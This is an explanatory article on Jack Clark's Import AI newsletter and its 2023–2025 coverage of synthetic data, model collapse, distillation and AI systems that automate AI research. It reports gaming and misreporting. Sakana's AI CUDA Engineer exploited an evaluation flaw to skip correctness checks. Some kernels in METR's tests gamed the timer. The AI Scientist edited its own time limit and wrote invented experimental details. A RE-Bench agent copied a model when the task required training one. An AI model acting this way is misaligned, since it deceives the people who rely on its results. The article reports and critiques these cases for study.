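# Import AI on synthetic data and AI automating AI research, 2023–2025

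## The newsletter, its author and the ideas it followed

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has written it since August 2016. Between 2023 and 2025, Clark repeatedly wrote about how AI developers had begun to train models on data produced by other models, and how AI systems had begun to do parts of AI researchers' work. He inferred that these trends would speed up AI progress and make it harder for people to oversee. The weight those inferences deserve depends partly on the kind of publication they appeared in and on who made them.

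### Format and reach

The first *Import AI* (Clark, 2016) contained a handful of links with a sentence or two about each. The format is now much fuller. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) said that he reads research papers until he feels he understands them, summarizes each with a note on why it matters, and adds a short piece of fiction. He called the newsletter his "main hobby outside of work".

A typical issue covers an odd mixture of subjects. *Import AI 383* (Clark, 2024), from August 2024, covered a guide to testing clusters of AI chips, a system that writes machine-learning papers, an attempt to steer live jellyfish with electrical pulses, and a collection of video from head-mounted cameras. Most items close with Clark's opinion, in a paragraph headed "Why this matters", followed by links to the source. The item on synthetic data that opens *Import AI 333* (Clark, 2023) lacks that heading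 and mixes his comments into the summary, so a reader has to separate the two. The story comes last, under the title "Tech Tales". In *Import AI 383* it was a list of files that a superintelligence had hoarded before its operators shut it down.

The newsletter's share of opinion grew over the period. In January 2024, Clark promised more "call it like I feel and see it" analysis in *Import 355*, and by December 2025 he was opening *Import AI 438* with a long personal essay before covering any research. He valued a weekly schedule over completeness, and sent out *Import AI 387* as a short issue because he preferred that to saving up material for a full one. He reached issue 482 in November 2026, an average of about nine issues every ten weeks over a decade.

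Clark's biography on his website, Import AI, puts the newsletter's readership at 70,000 a week. A later biography from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, puts it above 100,000. Both figures presumably come from Clark. Other writers' use of the newsletter is better evidence of its influence. In mid-2023, Platformer's *The AI is eating itself*, a column about machine-written text spreading across the web, credited *Import AI* for two studies and quoted Clark's comments on both, so its readers got his interpretation along with the findings.

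### What kind of evidence the newsletter offers

In *Import AI*, Clark selects and interprets other people's experiments and runs none of his own. Readers can check the measurements in an issue against the papers he links. His explanations of why a result matters are one well-informed reader's judgment, not supported by an experiment unless he cites one.

The less obvious difficulty is that Clark picks the papers he finds interesting, and there is no list of the ones he passed over. If ten items in a year covered AI systems improving AI systems, such research might have been spreading, or Clark might have been looking for it. This matters mainly because he uses the archive as evidence. In *Import AI 406*, Clark (2025) cited the "numerous cases" he had already covered to support the view that AI was starting to automate AI research. A year later he had an AI system search the back issues for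 everything that resembled such automation, and he based a long essay partly on the results.

In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) conceded that every benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) has its own flaws, but said he relies on the trend across all of them. This is reasonable if the flaws are unrelated, since they would then tend to cancel out, but less so if the benchmarks share a bias. Tasks that a computer can mark automatically are easier to turn into benchmarks than tasks that need an expert's opinion, so even a large set of benchmarks may provide little evidence of how well AI systems do tasks that need expert assessment.

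Clark reports limitations as well as successes, often prominently. A December 2023 item on models that help produce their own training data has a paragraph headed "Don't get too excited", which lists what the method still needs from people. The newsletter is a good record of what an attentive insider noticed and when, but a poor basis for estimating how common something was.

### The author's double position

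Clark came to AI through journalism. He covered distributed computer systems for The Register, a technology news site, and then neural networks for Bloomberg, according to his newsletter's Substack page. In the fourth *Import AI*, three weeks after the newsletter began, Clark (2016) announced that he was joining OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, as its strategy and communications director, and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He became OpenAI's policy director and then left to co-found Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of language models. He has therefore worked for an AI company for nearly the whole time he has written *Import AI*.

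Clark was a founding member of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI progress, and sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024. At Anthropic he has been head of policy and, more recently, head of public benefit.

Clark has a clear conflict of interest, because he comments on a technology that his company builds and sells, and sometimes on the product itself. The essay that opened issue 438 describes an evening he spent with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and his amazement at what it built. Some of the evidence in issue 455 comes from Anthropic's measurements of its own models. The general message that AI will soon be far more powerful also suits a company whose customers and investors are paying for that progress.

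In issue 458 Clark wrote that slowing AI development would likely be a good thing if it could be done elegantly, which is unusual for someone selling AI and suggests that the newsletter is more than advertising. A cynic could answer that warnings about a product's power also promote it. Unlike an ordinary journalist, Clark presumably knows things about unreleased systems that he cannot print. In issue 455 he stated that his reasoning came "primarily from public information", so outsiders can follow the argument without having to trust him about what goes on inside Anthropic.

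Clark addressed his own position when he published a lecture he had given in October 2026 at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In his introduction to the text in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) described himself as both "a narrator of what is happening in AI" and one of the agents behind it, and said he was trying to be truthful and to be clear "about my own culpability". Culpability is a stronger word than a routine disclosure would contain, but it concerns his responsibility for what AI does to the world. The admission does not settle the question raised by a conflict of interest, which is whether his judgment of the evidence is sound. Readers still have to check that against the studies.

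### How developers build a language model

Clark followed two changes in how developers make language models. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It contains adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. The work has four main steps, which developers repeat many times.

Developers begin by gathering data, mostly text that people wrote for other purposes, such as web pages, books and computer code. Staff or contractors remove the low-quality text and write good example answers to sample questions. An AI system can help with the cleaning, and it can also write the training material. *Synthetic data* is training data that an AI model has produced, rather than data collected from people or the world. For example, a developer might have a model write 100,000 school arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and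 then train another model on them.

One common use of synthetic data is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. For example, a company whose large model answers customers' questions well but costs too much to run could collect a million of its answers, train a small model to imitate them, and use the small model instead. Because distillation relies on a stronger model that already exists, it does not by itself show that training models on one another's outputs can produce a model better than the current best.

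The next step is writing the training code, the software that feeds in the data, adjusts the numbers and divides the calculation among sometimes thousands of chips. Its lowest level consists of GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics chip and largely determine how fast those calculations run. An AI system can draft and test this code, and rewrite a slow kernel to make it faster.

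The next stage is experiments. A full training run is expensive, so researchers first try ideas on small models, such as a different mixture of data or a larger adjustment at each training step. In issue 455 Clark described the usual cycle as taking a system that works, enlarging part of it, fixing what breaks, and scaling up again. He thought that little of this needs brilliant insight. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use a computer and carry out a series of actions, can start the runs, read the logs, restart runs that crash and choose the next setting to try.

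Finally, developers evaluate the model using benchmarks or people's ratings of its answers. An *automatic evaluator* is a program that scores an answer without human judgment. If the task is to write a program that sorts a list, the evaluator runs the program on a few hundred lists and checks that each one comes out in order, which takes seconds. But Clark (2023), in *Import AI 353*, pointed out that for many of the most important problems nobody knows how to write such a check. For example, there is no quick test of whether legal advice was wise. Developers can have a second model grade such answers, but the scores are then only as reliable as that model's grading.

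Evaluation can also help produce training data. If a model writes a thousand solutions and an evaluator removes the wrong ones, the next model can train on the rest. In the same issue, Clark called this "AI bootstrapping", meaning the use of AI "to generate the ingredients for successor systems to train on". He applied the term to data there, but he also counted a system that searched for new mathematical ideas as a sign of bootstrapping. His usage therefore covers any case in which AI systems make the data, code or ideas that go into better AI systems.

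*Automated AI research* is a broader term for AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. In a small example, a researcher asks an agent to find the training settings at which a model learns fastest. While the researcher is away, the agent writes the scripts, does forty short training runs and reports the results. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, distinguished the help that AI companies were already getting with code, papers and training data from future systems that might handle the entire development cycle alone. Much of the disagreement about automated research concerns how far that existing help is from full automation.

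Researchers have since built tests that cover the whole process of building a model. In *Import AI 481* (November 2026), Clark described FrontierML, a benchmark that gives an agent a task description, twelve hours on an ordinary computer without graphics chips, and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing. The agent decides what kind of model to build, finds the data, writes the training code and evaluates successive versions.

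*Recursive self-improvement* means that an AI system develops its own more capable successor, which can then do the same. Model A would design and train model B, which, being better at the job, would design and train model C. In issue 458 Clark compared this to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head with no outside technology. The comparison is apt but stricter than the definition, since a model that trains its successor would still run on chips and electricity that other companies supply. Recursive self-improvement also requires more than automated research. An agent could do much of a laboratory's work for years while people still decided what the next model should be, and that would not meet the definition.

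### The coverage from 2023 to 2025

Clark returned to these subjects as new papers appeared, without having planned a series. Four issues of the newsletter mark the main changes in his emphasis.

- On 26 June 2023 he led issue 333 with a warning about synthetic data, under the headline "Synthetic data makes models stupid", though he allowed that it still had a place alongside real data.
- On 18 December 2023, in issue 353, he was more hopeful and presented bootstrapping as something that had begun to show "signs of life". He also suggested that AI systems could already serve as "automated scientists" on some narrow problems.
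- On 19 August 2024, in issue 383, he took up the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities that proposes research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers.
- On 31 March 2025, in issue 406, he discussed Eth and Davidson's report and treated automated AI research as a problem of governance, since it would speed up a field that he already considered "broadly ungovernable".

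## Training on AI-generated data

The first item in issue 333 covered *The Curse of Recursion*, a paper by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto and Imperial College London. They trained successive generations of models on the outputs of earlier ones, and the models got worse. Clark thought this was a big deal because developers were already using synthetic data to train successor models. Less than a year later, he was treating synthetic data as an ordinary part of training. Most of that change makes sense because later experiments rarely used the data in the way that had failed.

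### Model collapse

Successive models lose variety and accuracy when they train mainly on earlier models' outputs, an effect the researchers named *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the version *Nature* later published, describes an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, and a late stage, in which its outputs hardly resemble the original data and vary much less.

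Rare cases vanish first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose a word occurs once in a corpus of a million words, and a model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly generates a new corpus of the same length. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the new corpus, while a word that occurred five times has less than a 1% chance of disappearing. A model trained only on the new corpus cannot learn a word that is missing from it, so the loss is permanent.

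The overall spread of the data shrinks too. Suppose someone takes 100 measurements from a bell curve and fits a new curve to them by calculating their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), then draws 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats. The points in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so with 100 points the fitted variance is on average 1/100, or 1%, too small. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its starting value.

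Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant but does not prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the variance in each run still goes to zero, even though a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant. They also found that collapse takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round, so with a million samples it would take around a million rounds. Common words also survive for a very long time, and only rare ones disappear quickly.

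Collapse may be less remote than this suggests, because Suresh and colleagues studied what they called "almost toy-like" models and assumed near-perfect fitting. Real models have two further sources of error, according to Shumailov and colleagues. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. The next model then learns these errors as if they were facts. Clark noted this in his summary, warning that the models would produce a narrower range of outputs and introduce wrong ones.

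The main language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned the already trained model, or trained it further, on a smaller dataset of Wikipedia text. They had it write a continuation for every passage, fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text (lower is better). The model fine-tuned on real text scored 34. Its successors, which saw none of the original text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, the degradation was minor.

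Two details make the result less alarming. Even the degraded models predicted Wikipedia text better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning, when its perplexity was 115. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual text before the next model is trained. This probably exaggerated the loss of variety.

Clark reported that real data reduced the damage, and that the harm came from replacing real data one-for-one with synthetic data. His headline was stronger than his text. He also asked whether the web would become a "giant anticompetitive trap", because companies that had copied it before chatbots became popular would have clean data that newcomers could no longer collect. That worry assumes that machine-written text will swamp the web and that nobody will be able to filter it out, and the experiment tested neither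 assumption.

A developer who pays people to write new text cannot assume that they wrote it themselves. The same issue covered a study from EPFL, a Swiss university, which suggested that some paid writers were passing the work to chatbots. The researchers had 44 online crowdworkers produce 48 summaries, and estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33–46% of them. They based the estimate on a classifier trained to recognize machine-written summaries and on records of whether workers pasted in text. Clark flagged the small sample. Summarizing is also an unusually easy job to hand to a chatbot, so the percentage is a poor guide to crowdwork in general.

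A few weeks later, in *Import AI 335*, Clark reported a second warning, from researchers at Rice University and Stanford, under a title that called synthetic data "a bad AI drug". The researchers trained successive generations of models in three ways. Models trained only on synthetic data lost quality or diversity. Adding synthetic data to a fixed set of real data only delayed the decline. Using enough fresh real data in each generation prevented it, and a modest amount of synthetic data could even improve the results. Clark suggested that developers think of synthetic data as salt. The comparison fits the finding but emphasizes quantity, and later work found that what happens to the old data matters at least as much.

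### Adding synthetic data to real data

The most direct reply came from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), who pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most of the earlier experiments had replaced each generation's data with the next model's output. But old web pages mostly stay up while new ones appear, and developers have trained on larger and larger collections.

Researchers compared replacing training data with adding to it, using a collection of simple children's stories and small language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. When each new model trained only on stories from the previous model, its predictions of the original stories got worse with every round. Predictions stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals.

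Since the second version also gave later models more data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the training set grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so part of the benefit came from the original data.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let C be the error of the first model, which trains on real data. If each round replaces the data, the expected error after n rounds is

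C × n

because every round adds a fresh dose of noise. If the data accumulate, it is

C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set when they are added, so their contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/i². The sum of these factors over all rounds never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by about 1.55. After a thousand rounds, the factors are 1,000 and less than 1.65.

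This seems to contradict the Rice and Stanford finding that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Much of the conflict comes from experimental design. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, nearly all of the Rice and Stanford experiments drew a new batch of synthetic data from the latest model each time and discarded the earlier batches. The two groups also used different standards: Gerstgrasser's group counted a model as safe from collapse if its error stayed below some limit, while the Rice and Stanford group was concerned with any drift from the original data, even if the drift had a limit.

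A bounded error can still be noticeable. In a test on pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The language models were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment did not test how well the rarer features of human writing survive. The results are good evidence that replacement caused most of the dramatic failures, but weaker evidence that a large model would lose nothing.

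By 2025 developers had largely gone ahead with training on AI-generated data. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) described it as common practice to use one large model to produce data for training or evaluating another. In September 2026, *It's All Training* presented a "fully synthetic" recipe for training language models. None of this refutes the original collapse experiments, which concerned many rounds of indiscriminate reuse rather than the careful preparation of synthetic text for one model.

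The theory is less settled. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that a model which trains on its own outputs must forget, but it defines forgetting as any resulting change in the model's predictions, which could include an improvement, and it calls its own explanation tautological. A more practical question is what happens when models from different developers train on one another's outputs, as they do when the developers all collect text from the same web. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have examined the long-term effects, even though keeping some human data is a simple remedy when a single model trains on its own outputs.

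### Filtering a model's own answers

In December 2023, issue 353 covered a method that uses a model's outputs much more selectively. Google DeepMind's ReST^EM (a form of "reinforced self-training") has a model practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using competition mathematics problems from a benchmark called MATH and introductory programming problems from one called APPS. Each round went as follows:

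1. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 programming problems.
2. An automatic evaluator compared each mathematical answer with the known one, or ran each program on test cases, and rejected the failures.
3. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not crowd out hard ones.
4. They fine-tuned the original base model on the solutions that remained, and used the improved model to write solutions for the next round.

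The evaluator is the main reason this does not end in collapse. In the collapse experiments, nothing kept a model's mistakes out of the next model's training data. Here, the evaluator filters out most mistakes using known answers and test cases, which supply information from outside the model. Some mistakes still get through because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Going back to the base model each time also limits how far the model can drift.

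On MATH, Singh and colleagues reported test accuracy gains of 5.94% for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34% for a larger one. Most of the improvement came in the first round, but repeating the process helped a little. The larger model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. On APPS, performance fell in the second round. The researchers suspected overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its practice problems instead of a general skill, because APPS had only about a third as many problems as MATH.

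More surprisingly, a copy of the model fine-tuned on one of its own correct solutions to each of about 5,000 MATH problems did better than a copy fine-tuned on one human solution to each of the same problems. The researchers guessed that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write anyway. The method can't teach a model anything from problems it never solves, and roughly a third of the 7,500 problems had no correct solution in the pool.

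It is hard to tell how much of the gain was new ability. The fine-tuned model did better than the base model even when both had many attempts at a problem, which suggests it had learned something. But its advantage was typically largest when each had a single attempt, as one would expect if the training mostly made the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

In issue 353, Clark saw this as one of the early signs that bootstrapping could work, along with FunSearch, a system that searched for new mathematical ideas. He reasoned that if the trend continued, data would become less important relative to models. Developers would spend a smaller share of an AI system's budget on datasets and more on the base model, since they could turn its computing power into further improvements.

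This inference is reasonable for problems like those in MATH. ReST^EM replaced human-written solutions, but it still needed people to collect a fair number of problems for each new kind of task. It also needed a reward function, a rule for scoring answers, which a computer could ideally apply by itself. Clark reported both requirements. They suggest that the value of data would shift from worked answers, which would become easy to produce, to good problems with checkable answers, which would become scarce. An average gain of about 6%, with a decline by the second round on one of the two tasks, was weak evidence for a forecast about the whole field, and Clark's forecast depended heavily on its "if".

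### Synthetic data becomes routine

In April 2024, Clark (2024) covered *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data for Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Import AI 369*. The survey's examples ranged from mathematics and translation to teaching models to use software tools. Clark wrote that the question was no longer whether to use synthetic data but how much, and he referred back to issue 333 for the danger of using too much. He said "garbage in, garbage out" had become less of a worry because AI systems had improved dramatically and their output was no longer garbage.

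Better models make fewer errors, but that is only part of the explanation. Even a perfect model loses rare cases when it learns from a finite sample of its own output, as in the example of the missing word. What developers did with the data also mattered, as the survey's examples show. Code is attractive partly because a computer can run it to see whether it works, while ensuring that synthetic mathematics is correct remained "a significant challenge".

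Three months later, Clark (2024), in *Import AI 378*, described an attempt to deal with the loss of variety. If someone asks a model for a million mathematics problems, many will be near copies of each other. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent therefore asked for each problem on behalf of a different imaginary person. To invent these personas, they showed a model a piece of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. They then asked for people connected to each persona, such as a nurse's patient or colleague, and repeated this step six times, ending with about a billion personas.

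For the main test, GPT-4 wrote one problem for each of 1.09 million personas, and an OpenAI model wrote the solutions. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open Chinese model, on this data. It scored 64.9% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 59.7% for a Qwen model ten times its size. GPT-4 Turbo, closely related to the models that produced the training data, scored 73.4%.

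This was distillation, and the student stayed below its teacher's level. Clark acknowledged that synthetic data had so far mostly let a small model approximate a bigger one, but he thought sufficiently varied data might also train successors "smarter than their originators". His evidence was a chess study from Harvard and Princeton in the same issue. The researchers trained models on games by players below a certain rating, and some of the models played above it. In effect, the model takes a majority vote among the players, and since different players make different mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out.

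The inference from chess players to personas is doubtful, because the players were separate people with separate weaknesses, whereas one model writes as all billion personas. The personas usefully vary the questions, but if GPT-4 misunderstands some part of probability theory, it will misunderstand it whether it is writing as a nurse or a patient. Clark came close to this point when he wondered whether progress might require a variety of models built by different groups. He nevertheless ended the item on the personas by asking whether this was what the beginning of a "slow takeoff", a gradual acceleration towards far more capable AI, would feel like.

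### When distillation pays

Distillation was in the news in early 2025 because of rumours that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used outputs from an OpenAI model to build its R1 model. In *Import AI 400*, Clark covered a study in which Apple researchers worked out scaling laws for distillation, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the data and computing power used to train it. The researchers used student and teacher models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and up to 512 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

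Distillation worked better than ordinary training when the student had a modest amount of text to learn from, but ordinary training always worked better with enough text or computing power. The cost of the teacher also matters, so distillation makes most sense for a developer who already has a teacher and wants several students from it, such as a company with a good large model that needs separate small ones for phones, cars and customer service. Clark's headline compared distillation with fine-tuning, but the passage he quoted compares it with supervised pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

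The researchers found that a stronger teacher could produce a worse student if the teacher's abilities were too far beyond what the student could imitate, a problem they called the capacity gap. Clark compared the student to a five-year-old who can learn something from a high school mathematics teacher but would only be confused by a postgraduate tutor. The best teacher tended to be slightly larger than the student, but how well the teacher predicted text mattered more than its size.

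Clark saw this as "the science of proliferation". He argued that distillation, along with methods for training and running models across scattered computers, would move powerful AI out of a few companies' data centres and into many more hands. His employer, Anthropic, has a commercial interest here because it sells access to models whose outputs a competitor could use for distillation. The argument is still sound, because a follower can get much of a model's ability without paying for all the research behind it. But distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it helps the leading developer less. That developer has to find improvements elsewhere, for instance in answers that an evaluator has checked or in better training methods.

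## AI systems that write code and run experiments

An automatic evaluator can also guide a search for new ideas. In issue 353, which also covered ReST^EM, Clark described FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs. Over the next two years he covered AI systems that did more and more of a researcher's job, from writing a single function to producing a whole paper.

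### FunSearch

To use FunSearch, a person writes an evaluator that scores solutions, and a program with a gap where the crucial function should go. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It puts some of its best programs so far into a language model's prompt.
2. The model writes a new version of the missing function.
3. The evaluator runs the completed program and scores the result.
4. Programs that work join the pool, which the system keeps in separate groups so that one early success does not crowd out other approaches.

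FunSearch uses Google's PaLM 2 to produce better programs without training the model further, unlike ReST^EM, which improves the model.

DeepMind's best-known result concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. Each point in the grid has n coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512, up from the previous record of 496.

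The second result was a rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible. When the items arrive one at a time, a standard rule puts each into the fullest box that still has room. This tends to leave small gaps that nothing fits. FunSearch's rule put an item in a nearly full box only when the fit was very tight, and it used fewer boxes in DeepMind's tests.

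Clark described this as turning computing power into insights, with the "big caveat" that it worked because a short program can score solutions to both problems. He added that many problems would be trivial to solve if we knew how to measure success. Cap sets are a counterexample, because it is easy to check whether three points lie in a line but still hard to find a large cap set. FunSearch is useful for exactly this kind of problem. People still had to choose the problem, write the evaluator and work out which part of the program to change.

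### GPU kernels

GPU kernels suit this kind of search well because an evaluator can compare a kernel's output with that of a slower program known to be correct, then time the kernel. A faster kernel also makes the next model cheaper to train, so, unlike a cap set, it feeds back into AI development.

In February 2025, issue 400 covered an experiment at the chip company NVIDIA. Engineers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write a kernel for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate each word in a text to the others. A verifier analysed the code and produced a new prompt for R1 to try again. After 15 minutes of repeating this, the engineers had an improved kernel. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and Clark thought this extra computing time was a crucial reason for the success. Progress on reasoning had sped up the seemingly unrelated work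 of kernel programming.

Clark headlined the item "AI bootstrapping is definitely here" but opened it by writing that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. The two statements are compatible because R1 improved one component of later systems and did not develop a successor. R1 was not used to choose which kernel to rewrite or what to train with the time saved. The saving may also be modest. If attention takes up 20% of a training run and a new kernel halves that time, the whole run becomes 10% shorter.

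Fifteen minutes of work on one kernel is weak evidence for "definitely". In the same item, Clark gave the better example of AlphaChip, Google's AI system for designing chips. As he had reported in issue 386, Google used it in three further generations of its main AI chip, so it had already contributed to hardware on which Google trains models.

In the next issue, *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) described a case in which this kind of search went wrong. The AI CUDA Engineer, from Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, translated ordinary machine-learning code into kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its chips. It then evolved faster versions of the kernels and combined the best. Sakana announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones. But a Twitter user who examined some of them noticed that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which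 let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Clark reported the flaw in his first item on the system and called some of the kernels "bogus". He still ran the item under a headline about "dramatically more efficient" kernels, with the subtitle "Recursive self improvement via evolution". One issue earlier, he had avoided the term "recursive self improvement" when describing similar work. He did not return to the episode in the next nine issues. In issue 406, he included kernel-writing systems among the past cases he cited but did not mention the faulty evaluation.

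METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into the same problem as Sakana in its own tests of kernel writing, published ten days before Clark's item. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes one kernel that was "way too fast". The researchers believed that it had been allocated memory that still held the correct answer. They found it by inspecting solutions by hand and discarded it, along with 17 kernels that ran several operations at once in a way their timer could not measure. A search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find any flaw in its evaluator, and a program that exploits the flaw can score higher than one that does the task as intended.

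In June 2025, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 415*, covered Stanford researchers who were making synthetic data to train a kernel-writing model and generated kernels good enough that they published the very preliminary results. By November 2026, Clark was using his terms more loosely. When Chinese researchers released a benchmark for writing kernels for Huawei's chips, he wrote in issue 482 that it would help China "do its own form of RSI" (recursive self-improvement), although by the definition he had used in issue 400 this was bootstrapping.

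### The AI Scientist

Sakana's AI Scientist, which Clark covered in August 2024, automated much more of the research process. It started from a template, a small working experiment that people had written, and went through three stages.

- **Ideas.** A language model proposed research directions, each with a plan for testing it, and rated them for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searched a database of published papers and dropped ideas that were too similar to existing work.
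- **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider planned a series of experiments and ran them in order. If one crashed or ran out of time, Aider received the error message and tried again. After each experiment it took notes, as a researcher might in a lab journal.
- **Write-up.** The system turned the notes and results into a paper in the usual format of a machine-learning conference.

Each paper cost $10–15, so a thousand would cost at most $15,000, far less than having experts read them carefully. Some would need careful reading, because the papers contained invented experimental details, little justification for the choices made and often overly positive interpretations of the results. Clark noted that overly keen graduate students make similar mistakes. The comparison is fair for the overly positive interpretations, but a student who invented experimental details would face serious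 consequences.

When some experiments exceeded the time limit, The AI Scientist tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The CUDA Engineer later got around its evaluation in a similar way. The AI Scientist's deeper problem was that it had no reliable way to judge whether an idea was worth testing, which was its most important judgment. A program can check whether an experiment ran, but the model had to rate its own proposals.

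Clark called the system a "toy example" and the quality of its insights dubious. But he predicted that by the summer of 2026 an AI system would have generated at least one "genuinely interesting research paper" from start to finish.

The AI Scientist-v2, which came out in April 2025, no longer needed a human-written template and explored many branching lines of experiment instead of following one list. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33, which was high enough for acceptance and roughly in the top 45% of submissions. That paper reported a failed attempt to make a model generalize better by adding a term to the training process. The change made no useful difference or did harm.

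An AI-generated paper had passed peer review more than a year before Clark's deadline, though at a workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference. It did not meet the other half of his prediction. In issue 408, Clark asked whether the system's research ideas were any good and answered "Not really". He wrote that null results show scientists where not to look, but that science advances through unusual connections and new ways of looking at data, and he saw neither in the system's work.

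In November 2026, a few months after the deadline, the startup Physical Superintelligence achieved a much more impressive result by using AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Clark wrote in *Import AI 480* that it was "rapidly going from remarkable to unremarkable" for computers to extend human knowledge. The AI Scientist-v2 paper does not fulfill his 2024 prediction, but by late 2026 the prediction looked modest. The proof is still closer to FunSearch than to the AI Scientist in one respect, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a machine-learning idea is interesting.

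### Tests against human researchers

Individual successes are weak evidence of how often an AI system succeeds or how it compares with a person. METR's *AI R D Evaluation Report* describes RE-Bench, a benchmark from late 2024 that compares AI agents with people on seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster or getting a model to predict more accurately. METR compared agents based on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts in total.

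Every agent did better than the people with two hours for each task, but the people did better than the best agent with eight hours, and they were still improving quickly. Real research projects last far longer than that. An expert spends much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code, while an agent can start trying solutions within minutes. The agent's later attempts add less, partly because it has trouble building on what it has learned.

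RE-Bench also had scoring problems. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, METR's Neev Parikh discussed an agent that copied an existing model when the task required it to train one.

METR then looked for a measure that could track progress over several years. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed people on tasks that took from a few seconds to eight hours, including those in RE-Bench, and had models attempt the same tasks. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to find the length at which success crossed 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, this was about 50 minutes. The best models' time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

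If that continued, models would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in about four and a half years, after between seven and eight more doublings. Growth has been faster. In issue 455, from May 2026, Clark gave a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Getting from 50 minutes to 12 hours took little more than a year, while at the old rate it would have taken 27 months. The 12-hour figure is somewhat uncertain, because the longest tasks in the original study took people only about eight hours.

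Clark argued in issue 405 that people rarely do anything that takes more than a few days without breaking it into pieces, so an AI system with a horizon of some tens of hours could do most of what people do. The weak point is reliability. If a project has ten pieces that must all work and nobody catches the failures, an agent that succeeds at each piece half the time will finish the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per piece, it will finish about one time in nine. Clark reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% success was only 15 minutes. An agent that fails often can still save a lot of work, but only if someone can spot the failures easily.

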